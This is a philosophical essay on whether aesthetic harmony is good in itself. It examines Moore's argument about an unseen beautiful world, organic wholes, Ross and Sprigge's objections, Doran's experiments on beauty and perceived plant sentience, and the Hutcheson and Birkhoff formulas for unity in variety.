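# Aesthetic harmony as a ground of intrinsic value

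## What it would mean for harmony to be good in itself

Aesthetic harmony is a fit among different parts that makes them a whole, as when four instrumental lines make one piece of music. Harmony may be good only because people enjoy it and want it around them. Some philosophers hold instead that harmony, beauty or balance has value in itself, so that it would be worth something even if nobody enjoyed it or wanted it. The dispute belongs to value theory, the branch of philosophy concerned with which things are good and what makes them good.

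Suppose a woman is alone at home, listening to a recording of a string quartet. She follows the four lines, hears how they relate to one another, and enjoys the music. Halfway through, she goes out and leaves the recording playing in the empty house. The music has the same structure as it would if she had stayed, but she no longer hears or enjoys it, and any wish she had to hear the end is unfulfilled. Most people would say that something of value was lost when she left, but it is harder to say whether all of the value was lost.

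The American moral philosopher William Frankena drew up a long list of things that might be good in themselves, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reproduces. One entry covers beauty, harmony and proportion in the objects people contemplate, and another covers harmony and proportion in one's own life. Aesthetic experience has a separate entry.

### Which parts, which whole

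"Harmony" can mean a formal feature of an object whose many different parts fit together. This is usually called unity in variety, which Francis Hutcheson made into a formula in the eighteenth century. Harmony can also be experienced, when a person's feelings or perceptions fit with one another, or relational, when a person fits with something outside them, such as a family or the natural world. One kind can easily occur without another, as when a miserable man hears a perfectly ordered fugue.

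The idea is old in both Greece and China. The Greek *harmonia* meant a joining or fitting together, and tradition credits the followers of Pythagoras with discovering that consonant notes stand in simple ratios, 2:1 for the octave and 3:2 for the fifth. *Harmony in Design* (Lomas and Xue, 2022) traces the Chinese idea back to Shi Bo, who argued around 700 BCE that a single sound is nothing to hear and a single colour makes no pattern. Confucius also distinguished harmony from sameness, saying that the good person seeks harmony and the petty person seeks sameness. In the *Doctrine of the Mean*, a Confucian classic, harmony is the state in which pleasure, anger, sorrow and joy arise and act in due degree. Confucian thinkers also looked for harmony in families, states and the human place in nature.

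Lomas and Xue define harmony as a process that integrates diverse parts into a whole so that the parts and the whole strengthen each other. This definition may serve designers well, but strengthening something already does it some good, so the claim that harmony is good hardly needs an argument. The claim is worth disputing only if one can recognise that parts fit together before asking whether their fit is good.

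### Good in itself and good for someone

Intrinsic value is the value a thing has in itself, apart from anything it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the notion by asking why it is good to help people in need. It is good because they get what they need, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually the answer has to be that something "just is" good, and that thing has intrinsic value. Its value still depends on its ordinary features. Someone who thinks a quartet is good because its parts fit together can therefore also think it is good in itself, since the fit is part of the music and not a further result of it. Harmony could be a *ground* of intrinsic value in this sense.

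In *Principia Ethica* (1903), which set many of the terms of this debate, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something is good in itself by imagining it existing alone and asking whether its existence would be good. The test keeps a thing's effects out of the judgement of its worth, but it doesn't help when two people imagine the same thing and judge it differently.

Well-being is a narrower idea. It is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, which can differ from how good the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting, though looking at it may be good for the viewer. Conversely, a villain's good health is good for him, but one may still think it bad that he has it.

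Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is intrinsically good for someone and only pain or displeasure is intrinsically bad. Preference theorists, also called desire theorists, hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires or preferences are satisfied. Objective list theorists hold that several things, such as knowledge, friendship and aesthetic appreciation, are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Aesthetic appreciation here means perceiving a thing's beauty and responding to it with fitting feeling.

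Hedonists, preference theorists and objective list theorists can all agree that the first half of the quartet was good for the woman who heard it, but they disagree about why. A hedonist will say it was good because she enjoyed it, and a preference theorist will say it was good because she wanted to hear the piece. An objection to the second answer goes back to Aristotle, who held that people desire things because they think them good, so the desire can't be what makes them good. A preference theorist may reply that her thinking the music good explains why she wants it, even if there is nothing for that thought to be right about. An objective list theorist can say that it was good for her because she perceived something beautiful and responded as it deserved.

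Moore rejected the phrase "good for". He thought that when people call a pleasure "my good", they can only mean that the pleasure is good or that their having it is good. So when he praised the appreciation of beauty, he meant that it makes the world better, rather than that it is good for the person who appreciates it.

### Four claims

With these terms in hand, "harmony is good in itself" turns out to cover at least four different claims.

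1. Harmonious things are good even if nobody perceives them.
2. Appreciating harmonious things is good for a person beyond the pleasure it gives.
3. Pleasure itself consists in a kind of harmony.
4. The arrangement of a life or a world adds value beyond the value of its contents.

Anyone who thinks the unheard half of the quartet is worth something has to give up welfarism, the view that well-being is the only value, because that half is good for nobody. They also have to accept that there is some reason, however slight, to let the machine run, or to protect a cave that no one will ever enter from flooding. Moore defended a claim of this kind by imagining a beautiful world that nobody ever sees. Hedonism about well-being is compatible with such claims, since it only concerns what is good for someone, though few people would be tempted to combine the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's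 *Hedonism* states a wider thesis, that a thing has non-instrumental value if and only if it is an instance of pleasure, which rules out any non-instrumental value in unheard music. A preference theorist can preserve part of the appeal. If someone wants the cave to survive, then on the standard version of the theory her desire is satisfied if it does, even if she never finds out, but the value then depends on her wanting it.

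To test whether appreciation itself makes a life better, suppose one person follows the quartet while another lies in a hot bath, and their pleasure is equally intense and lasts equally long. An objective list theorist who counts appreciation as a good will say the listener is better off, other things equal. Jeremy Bentham, who measured pleasures chiefly by their duration and intensity, would have to disagree. John Stuart Mill wanted to say the listener is better off and remain a hedonist, by holding that some pleasures are of higher quality than others, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether he can do both. If the higher quality of the listener's pleasure makes it more pleasant, the two pleasures were never equal. If it adds value without adding pleasantness, something other than pleasantness is making her life better. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal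 Good*, attributes a hybrid view to Derek Parfit, Susan Wolf and Shelly Kagan, among others. On this view the good is a whole that combines a subjective state such as pleasure with an objective one such as knowledge, so the listener would need both the music and the enjoyment. None of these positions requires the music to have any value without a listener.

The claim that pleasure consists in harmony is different, because it is about what pleasure is. Hedonists already disagree about that. Some think pleasure is a certain feel that experiences have, and others think it is a way of being directed at an object, as when someone delights in the day. A hedonist could add the theory that pleasure is a harmonious state of the mind or brain without giving anything up. It would even follow that this sort of harmony is present wherever there is anything good. But a hedonist can't so freely say that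 pleasure is good *because* it is harmonious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a complete hedonism also includes the view that pleasantness is what makes pleasure good, and someone who thinks pleasure is good because it fulfils our nature rejects that view. So does someone who thinks pleasure is good because it is harmonious, unless being pleasant and being harmonious in the relevant way are the same property. Either way, the claim has no bearing on the quartet itself, since someone who likes the sound of a pneumatic drill might be in a harmonious brain state while listening to one.

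The Oxford moral philosopher W. D. Ross gives the clearest example of how arrangement could matter. Suppose there is one good person and one bad person, and one of them is happy and the other unhappy. Ross thought it better that the good person be the happy one, though only the pairing differs. The analogous thought about a single life is that days which get steadily better make a better life than the same days in reverse order. A hedonist who adds up pleasures will rate the two lives equally. Hedonists often allow that whole lives and worlds can be intrinsically good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* point out, but they can mean only that a life has the value of the pleasures in it. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, gives the usual reply on their behalf, which is that improvement and variety have good effects (monotony is boring,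 for example) and perhaps people are responding only to those effects. This seems right about many actual lives. It is less convincing where the example stipulates that the pleasure is equal, unless people are bad at taking such stipulations seriously, which they may well be. One could also hold that pleasures are the only good *parts* of a life and still count their order. That view is close to hedonism, but it gives up the claim that only the amount of pleasure matters.

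### The principle of organic wholes

The claim about arrangement depends on Moore's principle that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and the claim about appreciation often does too. Moore stated the principle in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, using the example of consciousness of a beautiful object. He thought this consciousness has great value, although the object alone has little or none. Consciousness alone can't have much value either, since people are conscious of all sorts of neutral things and nobody thinks those states precious.

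A hedonist can easily answer the argument in that form by saying that the extra value is the pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes a harder case from Moore's later chapter on the ideal. A woman contemplates with admiration a quartet that she only imagines. For illustration, her state has a value of 3, and the existence of a quartet that nobody hears has a value of 0. If the quartet exists and causes her admiration, adding these values gives 3, but Moore held that the whole could be worth far more, say 10. If *a* and *b* are the values of the parts and *c* is the value that belongs to the whole as a whole, the total is *a* + *b* + *c*, here 3 + 0 + 7 = 10. Her pleasure may be the same whether or not the quartet exists, so the hedonist can't claim the 7 as extra pleasure and has to deny that this extra value exists.

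Moore assigned the 7 to the whole and insisted that each part keeps the value it had before. He thought that inferring the music must be valuable because it belongs to a valuable whole was like inferring that each of two stones is two because there are two of them. Thomas Hurka's *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (1998) calls this the holistic reading and contrasts it with a "conditionality" reading, defended by Christine Korsgaard, on which the parts themselves can change in value when they enter a whole. The quartet could then gain 7 when someone hears it and lose 7 when she leaves the room. The two readings can always reach the same total, and on either one the example gives the unheard music no value.

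The principle also blocks an argument for hedonism. Henry Sidgwick argued that because a world without pleasure would have no value, pleasure must be the only ultimate good. Moore answered that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the premise is true. Pleasure could be necessary for anything to have value, while other things still add to the value of the wholes that contain it.

None of this favours harmony in particular. The extra value can be negative. When someone takes pleasure in another's suffering, the whole seems at least as bad as the suffering alone, although pleasure is supposed to be good. A defender of harmony has to argue separately that fit among parts adds value. This is easiest to argue in art. Heathwood remarks that an ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful, and C. D. Broad gives the example of two pleasing tunes that can make a din when played together.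 But the value in these cases is aesthetic, and a hedonist will dispute that lives and worlds are like paintings in this respect.

Some philosophers reject the principle altogether. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, for example, casts doubt on it partly through the case of malicious pleasure. Those who want to keep addition need a rule about what to add. If three independent goods are worth 10, 20 and 30, the whole should be worth 60, but each pair of them is also a part of the whole, and including the pairs brings the total to 180. Michael Zimmerman proposes adding only the values of the simplest states that have any value. He argues that a bare state of being pleased has too little detail to have value, and that only being pleased *by this or that* does. A defender of appreciation could accept this easily, since she could assign the 10 directly to the state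 of admiring a quartet that exists, without adding up the values of its parts. The proposal is harder to accept for someone who believes that the order of a life matters, because the separate days of a life do seem to have values of their own.

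## Moore's two worlds: beauty that nobody sees

In his example of the admired quartet, Moore gave the existence of unheard music a value of 0, but earlier in *Principia Ethica* he had argued that beauty nobody perceives is worth more than that. He was arguing against Henry Sidgwick, who in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) had examined the things people commonly call good and found none that seemed good apart from all consciousness. People call landscapes good because they are beautiful, but Sidgwick thought nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. He added that people who call beauty objective usually mean only that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty exists apart from every mind.

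Sidgwick recognized the difficulty that people can pursue beauty as an end in itself, even when it competes with people's happiness. A painter may devote himself to his pictures without thinking about who will look at them, and a scholar may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who ends up knowing it. Sidgwick replied that this seems reasonable only until one sees the alternatives clearly. He expected most people to agree then that beauty is worth seeking only so far as it makes people happier or human existence more excellent.

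In this passage, Sidgwick rules out everything outside human life as a possible ultimate end, which leaves him to choose only between happiness and human excellence. Moore complains that Sidgwick never reconsiders what he has ruled out.

Moore answered that he did consider it rational to produce beauty that nobody would see. He asked his readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, filled with whatever they most admire on earth, such as mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, in exquisite proportion "so that no one thing jars against another". He then asked them to imagine the ugliest world they could, a single heap of filth. No human being has ever lived in either world or ever can, so nobody will enjoy the first or recoil from the second. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that people should do what they could to produce it rather than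 the ugly one.

The words "ever can" matter because Sidgwick was talking about *possible* contemplation, so he could value an undiscovered cave that someone might find one day. But Moore excludes only human beings, and a world of trees and rivers suggests birds and deer, whose pleasures most hedonists would count. The fair version of the experiment contains no minds at all, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it.

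### The argument in steps

1. If Sidgwick is right, beauty gives nobody a reason to produce something that no one could ever contemplate.
2. One can conceive of an extremely beautiful world and an extremely ugly one that no one could ever contemplate.
3. It is better that the beautiful world should exist than the ugly one.
4. Neither world affects any mind, so the beauty of the one and the ugliness of the other must make the difference.
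5. If one outcome is better in itself than another, and nothing better than either is attainable, anyone who can choose between them has a duty to produce the better one.
6. So someone who could produce only one of these worlds would have a duty to produce the beautiful one.
7. So Sidgwick is wrong, and the ultimate end of action includes something outside human existence.

Moore gives no further argument for the claim that the beautiful world is better. He says he can't help thinking it, and hopes that some readers will agree in such an extreme case.

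In *Principia*, Moore defined "one ought to do this" as meaning that doing it will produce the most good possible, so a reader who grants that the beautiful world is better has already granted a duty to produce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bertrand Russell soon persuaded him that the definition was wrong. If it were right, "one ought to do what produces the most good" would mean only that what produces the most good produces the most good. Moore then needed another defence of the connection between duty and producing the most good, and in *Ethics* (1912) he simply called it self-evident.

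A reader could agree that the beautiful world is better and still deny that anyone has a duty to bring it about. She might think, for example, that people owe their duties to someone, and neither world contains anyone to owe them to. Sidgwick could not easily take this position, because he defined the good as what one ought to desire. If he admitted that the beautiful world was better, he would have to admit that he ought to prefer it.

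The beautiful world may also be better than the heap of filth without being good. Moore concludes that the mere existence of beauty adds something to the goodness of the whole, even when there are people to enjoy it, but the comparison doesn't establish that much. Perhaps the heap of filth is bad and the beautiful world is worth nothing. Sidgwick would still be mistaken, since unseen ugliness would matter, but beauty would have no positive value of its own. To reach Moore's conclusion, one has to compare the beautiful world with no world at all, and people's preferences there are probably less firm.

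Doran, in *Aesthetic Animism*, takes Moore's talk of proportions and of things that jar as a sign that he had formal beauty in mind, the beauty of colours, shapes, sounds and their harmonious combinations. Moore's two worlds are also a flawed test of harmony in particular, because they differ in what they contain as well as in how it is arranged. A better experiment would use the same rock, water and light in both worlds, fitted together in one and scattered at random in the other. This would remove the revulsion at filth, which surely adds to the preference for the first world, though some of that preference may well survive.

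### How little the conclusion asks of anyone

In the same passage, Moore conceded that a choice between two such worlds is highly improbable, if not impossible. In any actual choice we must consider the effects on conscious beings, and he thought that some of these effects should always be preferred to the existence of mere beauty. He concluded that we must postpone the pursuit of beauty for its own sake whenever some greater good is equally attainable.

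Suppose a town can spend a grant either on treating sick people or on preserving a cave that it will then seal for good. Moore and any hedonist would both tell it to treat the sick people. They would hardly ever give different advice as long as there is someone to help, but Moore's concession that people come first no longer applies in a future without conscious beings.

The concession answers the natural complaint that the argument would have people neglect each other to beautify uninhabited planets. The argument still isn't trivial, because Sidgwick had claimed that unseen beauty gives *no* reason for action, and one imaginary case in which it gives a slight reason is enough to refute that.

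### The isolation test

The two worlds apply Moore's test of imagining a thing existing alone, which in its full form means imagining a universe with nothing else in it. In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, Moore (1922) effectively justified drawing conclusions about our universe from a judgement about such a strange one. He defined a kind of value as intrinsic when whether a thing has it, and to what degree, depends solely on the thing's own intrinsic nature.

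Suppose two exactly similar vases exist, one in a museum and one at the bottom of the sea. On this definition, they must have the same intrinsic value. Moving a vase can't change that value, and neither can removing the museum, its visitors or the sea. So if someone correctly judges that a vase would be good if it existed alone in the universe, the judgement also holds for the vase in the museum.

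Moore contrasted this with a theory on which "better" means "more favoured in the struggle for existence". Whether evolution favours one type of creature over another is an objective matter. But it depends on circumstances and the laws of nature, so the same creature could be better under one set of laws and worse under another. Moore therefore concluded that being better in this sense isn't intrinsic.

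A. C. Ewing, among others, did not accept so strict a definition. He thought a theory of value works better if intrinsic goodness can depend on some of a thing's relations. The usual example is knowledge, because a belief must be true to count as knowledge, and its truth depends on things outside it. If Ewing is right, the isolation test can miss real value. A painting might be good in itself only if someone sees it, and a person who imagined it alone would wrongly judge it worthless. This kind of error doesn't weaken the two-worlds argument much, because Moore judged that the isolated world *does* have value.

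The definition explains why a correct judgement about the isolated thing would also hold for the thing in its ordinary surroundings, but the test still depends on the person who runs it to judge correctly.

### Moore changes his mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the claim that unseen beauty has value was among the most contested in *Principia* in the years after it appeared. Moore backed away from it later in the same book, saying that beauty on its own has little value at most and may have none. This is why the unheard quartet can have a value of 0.

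Moore went further in *Ethics*. By then it seemed to him that nothing can be intrinsically good unless it contains both feeling and some other form of consciousness, and that nothing can be intrinsically bad unless it contains some feeling. If that is right, neither of his two worlds has any intrinsic value, good or bad, so the heap of filth is no worse than the mountains.

A defender of the 1903 argument can point out that Moore later rejected its conclusion by implication, without explaining what was wrong with the reasoning. He might have let the argument about the two worlds go because he no longer needed it. The goods he cared about most were the appreciation of beauty and the love of persons, and both can be valuable even if unseen beauty is not. His principle of organic wholes had also already given him a separate answer to Sidgwick's hedonism.

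This reply has some force, but a follower of Moore can rely on it less than other people can. Moore held that claims about what is good in itself rest on direct insight, and in the preface to *Principia* he called the attempt to prove them from anything else a sign of confusion. If insight is the only evidence, then Moore's later failure to see the value of unseen beauty is evidence of the same kind as his earlier success. He had thought carefully about the question. A defender of the original argument can say at most that his two reports roughly cancel out, so that we have to rely on other people's intuitions.

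Moore's 1922 paper classes beauty, along with goodness, as an intrinsic kind of value. He means only that whether a mountain is beautiful depends on the mountain and not on anybody's feelings about it. A mountain could be beautiful while its existence was neither good nor bad, so this classification is not a return to the earlier view.

### Ross and the power to please

W. D. Ross shared Moore's strict view that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, but he left beauty off his list of intrinsic goods. The list consisted of virtue, pleasure, the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous, and knowledge, and Ross said he could find nothing else that was not a combination of these. It seems unlikely that he left out beauty just to keep the list short. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, he thought it more important for a moral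 theory to capture the main convictions of common sense than to be simple or systematic.

Ross's reason was his account of beauty. In *The Nature of Goodness*, he rested much of his case about value on a discussion of beauty and goodness, which he treated differently. He took beauty to be the power of things to produce a certain kind of enjoyment in minds. The obvious way to fit this into a theory of value is to say that the enjoyment is good and the beautiful thing is good as a means to it. Moore's beautiful world is then like medicine in a universe without patients, able to cure but of no use.

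One can reply that a power doesn't disappear when nothing triggers it. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, so the unseen world would still be beautiful on Ross's account. This is correct but doesn't help much, because the dispute is about whether the unseen world is *good*. Doran makes this point against environmental philosophers who hoped that a dispositional account of beauty would give unseen nature a value of its own. He says the disposition could outlast everyone who might enjoy it, but its value would still plausibly disappear with them.

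A better reply starts from what gives the mountains their power to please, presumably something about how their shapes and colours go together. Moore could say that this arrangement is what is good, and that people notice it by enjoying it. Ross's account of the word "beautiful" does not rule that out.

A defender who gives this reply needs a way to say which arrangements are good without mentioning anyone's enjoyment. Creatures with different ears might hear a fugue as a din and delight in the noise of a building site. If we pick out the good arrangements by asking which ones human beings enjoy, it would be a strange coincidence if those same arrangements were the good ones in a universe without human beings. Harmony is a more promising standard than beauty, since one can at least try to say whether parts fit together before asking whether anybody likes the result.

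Moore has a version of the same problem. In *Principia* he defined the beautiful as whatever it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration. So the two-worlds argument has to show that something good to admire is also good when nobody can admire it. That may be true, but the definition gives no reason to expect it.

### Who is looking at the empty world?

Moore's experiment requires people to imagine the two worlds, and most will do it by picturing them. In *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?*, Sprigge suggests that this misled Moore. (The question in the title is whether the philosopher George Berkeley's principle that to be is to be perceived holds for value.) Moore believed he was conceiving of a beautiful world with no consciousness in it, but Sprigge suspects he was conceiving of that world as it would appear to someone enjoying it.

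Sprigge bases this diagnosis on the theory that if anything is objectively good, believing that it might come about must have some tendency to make one want it to. He calls this property being magnetic for the will. He thinks pleasure has it, because he finds it absurd that a species could anticipate pleasure and pain and yet pursue the pain. Nothing else seems to him to have it. When he tries to follow Moore's thought, he finds himself picturing the mountains as having an attraction that only a pleasant experience could really have. He concludes that people get their idea of goodness from pleasure and then confusedly apply it to things outside experience.

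Moore would probably have rejected the requirement. He allowed that the will is nearly always engaged when someone judges a thing good, but he thought there were exceptions. One could also accept the requirement and say that unseen beauty meets it. Moore believed that the world would be beautiful and that nobody would see it, and he was still attracted to its existence. Sprigge has to insist that an imagined pleasure attracted him, which Moore would dispute.

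The best reply is that an empty valley is still empty when someone imagines it. When geologists picture the Earth before there was life on it, they have to picture it from somewhere, but they don't suppose that anyone was standing there. If the need for an imaginer ruled out unseen beauty, it would also rule out unseen rocks. Sprigge, who has idealist sympathies, might accept that, but most of his readers won't.

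However, a weaker form of the objection survives. Even if people can conceive of the empty valley, their feeling that it is good might be a response to the picture in their heads, which they are enjoying as they imagine it. Moore encourages this by telling his readers to make one world as beautiful as they can and to fill the other with whatever disgusts them most. Filth disgusts people because of how it looks and smells and because it can make them ill, and none of this happens in a world without people.

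One can try to correct for the effect by describing the worlds without picturing them. The parts fit together in one world but not in the other, and nobody will ever know about either. The preference for the first world then seems much weaker, though perhaps it doesn't go away.

### Doran's plants

Environmental philosophers adapted Moore's argument. In 1973 Richard Routley asked whether the last people on earth would do wrong by destroying the natural world, and answered that they would, partly because they would leave behind an ugly and wrecked place. But Dale Jamieson warned that anyone who did this would also be an arrogant vandal, so people may be condemning the vandal's character. Many of Routley's successors have since stopped relying on visual beauty. Some prefer functional beauty, the beauty of a form that serves its purpose well. One pitcher plant, for instance, has a curved wall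 that reflects the calls of bats, which then roost inside and fertilise it. Philosophers who defend the plant on these grounds are ultimately appealing to its interest in growing, so its beauty is no longer the reason to protect it.

Doran returned to beauty that doesn't depend on function and asked where the intuition about it comes from. He hypothesizes that beautiful things put people into a state he calls ecstasy, following the writer Marghanita Laski, in which they feel moved, tender and somehow at one with the object. He thinks this leads them to represent the object as sentient and therefore as having intrinsic moral standing, that is, as deserving protection whatever its relation to humans or other creatures. Since plants are very unlikely to be sentient, this representation of them would be false.

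Doran tested this in two online experiments. To prepare the materials, 196 people helped him narrow 144 pictures of plants down to five beautiful ones (a dahlia, a crocus, a hydrangea and two peonies) and five ugly ones, including two kinds of pitcher plant. The first experiment had 302 American participants after exclusions. Doran randomly assigned each of them to the beautiful or the ugly set, and they picked the most beautiful or the ugliest plant, rated it, and reported their experience of it on 21 scales. He then told them that locusts had eaten the plant soon after the photo was taken, and asked how far they believed it would have felt pain.

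In Doran's analysis, seeing a beautiful plant instead of an ugly one raised the aesthetic rating by 5.33 points, each point of aesthetic rating raised the ecstasy score by 0.38, and each point of ecstasy raised the pain rating by 0.43. The product of these figures is about 0.87, which is close to the 0.86 he reports for the indirect effect of beauty on the pain rating (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 1.35). When he split ecstasy into components, only the feelings of being moved, transformed or united with the object mediated the effect, while feeling pleased, relaxed and uplifted did not.

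The second experiment, with 270 participants, added a version of the last-man story. A scientist called Fred and the plant in the picture survive an explosion that destroys all other life in the universe. In despair and anger, Fred pulls up the plant and shreds it. He knows that he will soon die and that no living thing could ever have eaten the plant, looked at it or even imagined it. Doran asked whether Fred had done something wrong. To address Jamieson's worry, he had written the story so that Fred wouldn't seem arrogant or malicious.

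| Route from the beautiful plant (compared with the ugly one) to the judgement that Fred did wrong | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty, ecstasy, belief that the plant feels pain | 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.43 |
| Beauty, ecstasy, with no step through pain | 0.73 | 0.28 to 1.18 |
| Ugliness, disgust, belief that the plant feels pain | −0.26 | −0.48 to −0.09 |

The minus sign in the last row means this route favoured the *ugly* plants. People who felt disgust also tended to attribute more pain to the plant, which Doran hadn't expected and hadn't found in the first experiment. He suggests they may have pitied it.

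These numbers fit the hypothesis less well than the paper's title suggests. About three quarters of the effect through ecstasy doesn't pass through the belief that the plant feels pain. The part that does is almost exactly the same size as the opposing effect through disgust, so false beliefs about sentience seem to have given the beautiful plants almost no net advantage over the ugly ones. The estimates also describe separate routes, and don't show that participants, on average, condemned Fred more for shredding a peony than for shredding a pitcher plant. Doran randomised only the pictures, and he acknowledges that people might feel ecstasy because they already see the plant as sentient.

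Doran offers some explanations of the larger route. Participants might see the plant as sentient but be unwilling to say so. They might sense something pure or morally good in it, or sense a purpose in it and infer that it has interests. He regards each as a poor basis for believing in moral standing, because plants can't be morally good, and if they have interests, the ugly ones have them too. But the experiments didn't measure any of these beliefs, so for now his explanations are conjectures about why the intuition might be unreliable.

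The evidence about sentience therefore undermines only one source of the intuition Moore relied on, apparently a minor one, and it may not apply even to that source in Moore's own example. Doran cites an earlier study by Arico and colleagues in which people took longer to deny that plants feel pain than to deny that clouds or vehicles do. Moore's world has trees, but it is mostly rivers, mountains and stars. Moore also asked which of two worlds would be better, whereas Doran asked whether a man had acted wrongly, and someone could easily think the beautiful world better without thinking the man had acted wrongly.

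Doran's broader argument doesn't depend on sentience. If people get the intuition only when they feel ecstasy, and not when they merely recognise that something is beautiful, they have probably failed to separate the value of their own experience from the value of the thing. This is close to the weaker form of Sprigge's objection, but with some data to support it.

The argument has force, but dependence on feeling isn't enough to discredit a judgement. Someone who feels no compassion may also fail to see why another person's pain is bad, and nobody concludes that the pain doesn't matter. A defender of Moore can say that ecstasy works in the same way, by making people attend to a value that was already there. But in the case of pain we can also point to the person who is suffering, while in the beautiful world there is only the beauty. Doran doubts that an unsupported intuition can justify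 much when other people have the opposite intuition and can give a reason for it.

The lack of a further reason would not have troubled Moore, since he thought every claim about intrinsic value eventually reaches a point where no further reason can be given. It would have been a bigger problem for him if the preference vanished whenever people stopped picturing the scene. Doran's experiments can't settle whether it does, because all his participants had a photograph in front of them, and he leaves landscapes to future work.

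## Unity in variety as a measure of value

If Moore's empty world is good because of how its mountains and rivers go together, it should be possible to rank such arrangements without asking who enjoys them. The usual suggestion for a measure is unity in variety, and people who accept it mostly agree about the extremes. *Another Look at Jared S. Moore's Comprehensive View of Beauty* (Focosi and Corvino, 2023) cites the American philosopher Jared Moore (not the author of *Principia Ethica*), who thought that variety without unity is a jumble and unity without variety is monotonous. Radio static is an example of the first, and a single note held for an hour is an example of the second. Almost everything people care about lies between these extremes, and ranking those things takes a more exact rule.

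### Hutcheson's polygons

In *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), Hutcheson proposed a rule for comparing the beauty of figures. If two figures are equally uniform, the more varied one is more beautiful, and if they are equally varied, the more uniform one is. He called this a compound ratio, which in the mathematics of his time meant a product. If *B* is beauty, *U* uniformity and *V* variety, then *B* is proportional to *U* × *V*.

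Hutcheson tested this measure on polygons. An equilateral triangle, a square, a regular pentagon and a regular hexagon are all regular, but each has more sides than the one before, so he ranked each as more beautiful than the last. Beyond some point people lose track of the sides and the beauty stops increasing. He also suspected that a heptagon is less beautiful because it has no parallel sides, but a regular pentagon has none either, and he ranked it above the square. Among four-sided figures, he ranked the more uniform higher, placing a square above a rhombus and a rhombus above a parallelogram with unequal sides. An ellipse that is nearly a circle is less uniform than a circle but more varied, so he judged the two about equally beautiful.

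Hutcheson applied the same rule to animals and theorems. Animals walk, fly and swim by means of one simple device, the contracting muscle. As for theorems, he thought people get no pleasure from learning that a cylinder is bigger than the sphere that just fits inside it, and that the sphere is bigger than a cone of the same height and width. But they are delighted to learn that the three volumes always stand in the ratio 3:2:1. The axiom that every whole is greater than its part also covers infinitely many truths, but it unites them too loosely for anyone to find it beautiful.

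Hutcheson's rule clearly ranks two objects only when they are equal in uniformity or variety, or when one has more of both. Suppose one pattern scores 4 for uniformity and 2 for variety, and another scores 2 for uniformity and 5 for variety. The products are 8 and 10, so the second pattern ranks higher. But he gave variety no unit, so someone could replace each variety score with its square root without changing which of two things counts as more varied. The products would then be about 5.7 and 4.5, and the first pattern would rank higher.

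Hutcheson used "beauty" for an idea in the mind, and said he did not see how objects could be called beautiful without a mind that has a sense of beauty. He therefore did not think an unseen world could have the beauty he was measuring. On his view, uniformity amidst variety is only the quality that produces the idea in human beings. Other animals may have different senses, and what looks shapeless or loathsome to us may be a paradise to them. His view is therefore close to the one Ross later held, and a hedonist can accept all of it.

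### Birkhoff's formula

In *Aesthetic Measure* (1933), the American mathematician George David Birkhoff quantified unity in variety with the formula *M* = *O*/*C*, where *M* is the aesthetic measure of an object, *O* is its order and *C* is its complexity. He reasoned that attending to a complex object takes effort and that finding order in it rewards the effort, so *M* is something like reward per unit of effort.

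For a polygon, *C* is the number of distinct straight lines on which the sides lie. Birkhoff calculated the order as

*O* = *V* + *E* + *R* + *HV* − *F*.

Here *V* is 1 if the figure is symmetrical about a vertical axis. *E* is 1 if it looks balanced enough not to topple over. *R* is half the number of positions in which the figure looks the same during one full turn, up to 3. *HV* is 2 if all the sides fit on a grid of horizontal and vertical lines, and *F* is a penalty for awkward features such as angles that are almost flat.

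A square resting on one side scores 1 for symmetry and 1 for balance. It looks the same in four positions, so *R* is 2, and it fits the grid, which adds another 2. It has no awkward features, so nothing is subtracted and its order is 6. Its sides lie on four lines, so its complexity is 4 and its aesthetic measure is 6/4 = 1.50.

| Polygon | *V* | *E* | *R* | *HV* | *F* | *O* | *C* | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
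| Square on one side | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 1.50 |
| Rectangle on one side | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Equilateral triangle on one side | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3 | 1.17 |
| Upright Greek cross | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |

Birkhoff scored ninety polygons in this way, and the square came first, with 1.5. Hutcheson had preferred the hexagon. A regular hexagon has a complexity of 6 because its sides lie on six lines, and no polygon can have an order above 7, so its score can't exceed 7/6, or about 1.17. Their rankings differ because Hutcheson multiplied by variety while Birkhoff divided by complexity. The psychologist Hans Eysenck later suggested multiplying order by complexity, which would give the Greek cross 48 and the square 24, reversing Birkhoff's ranking of the two.

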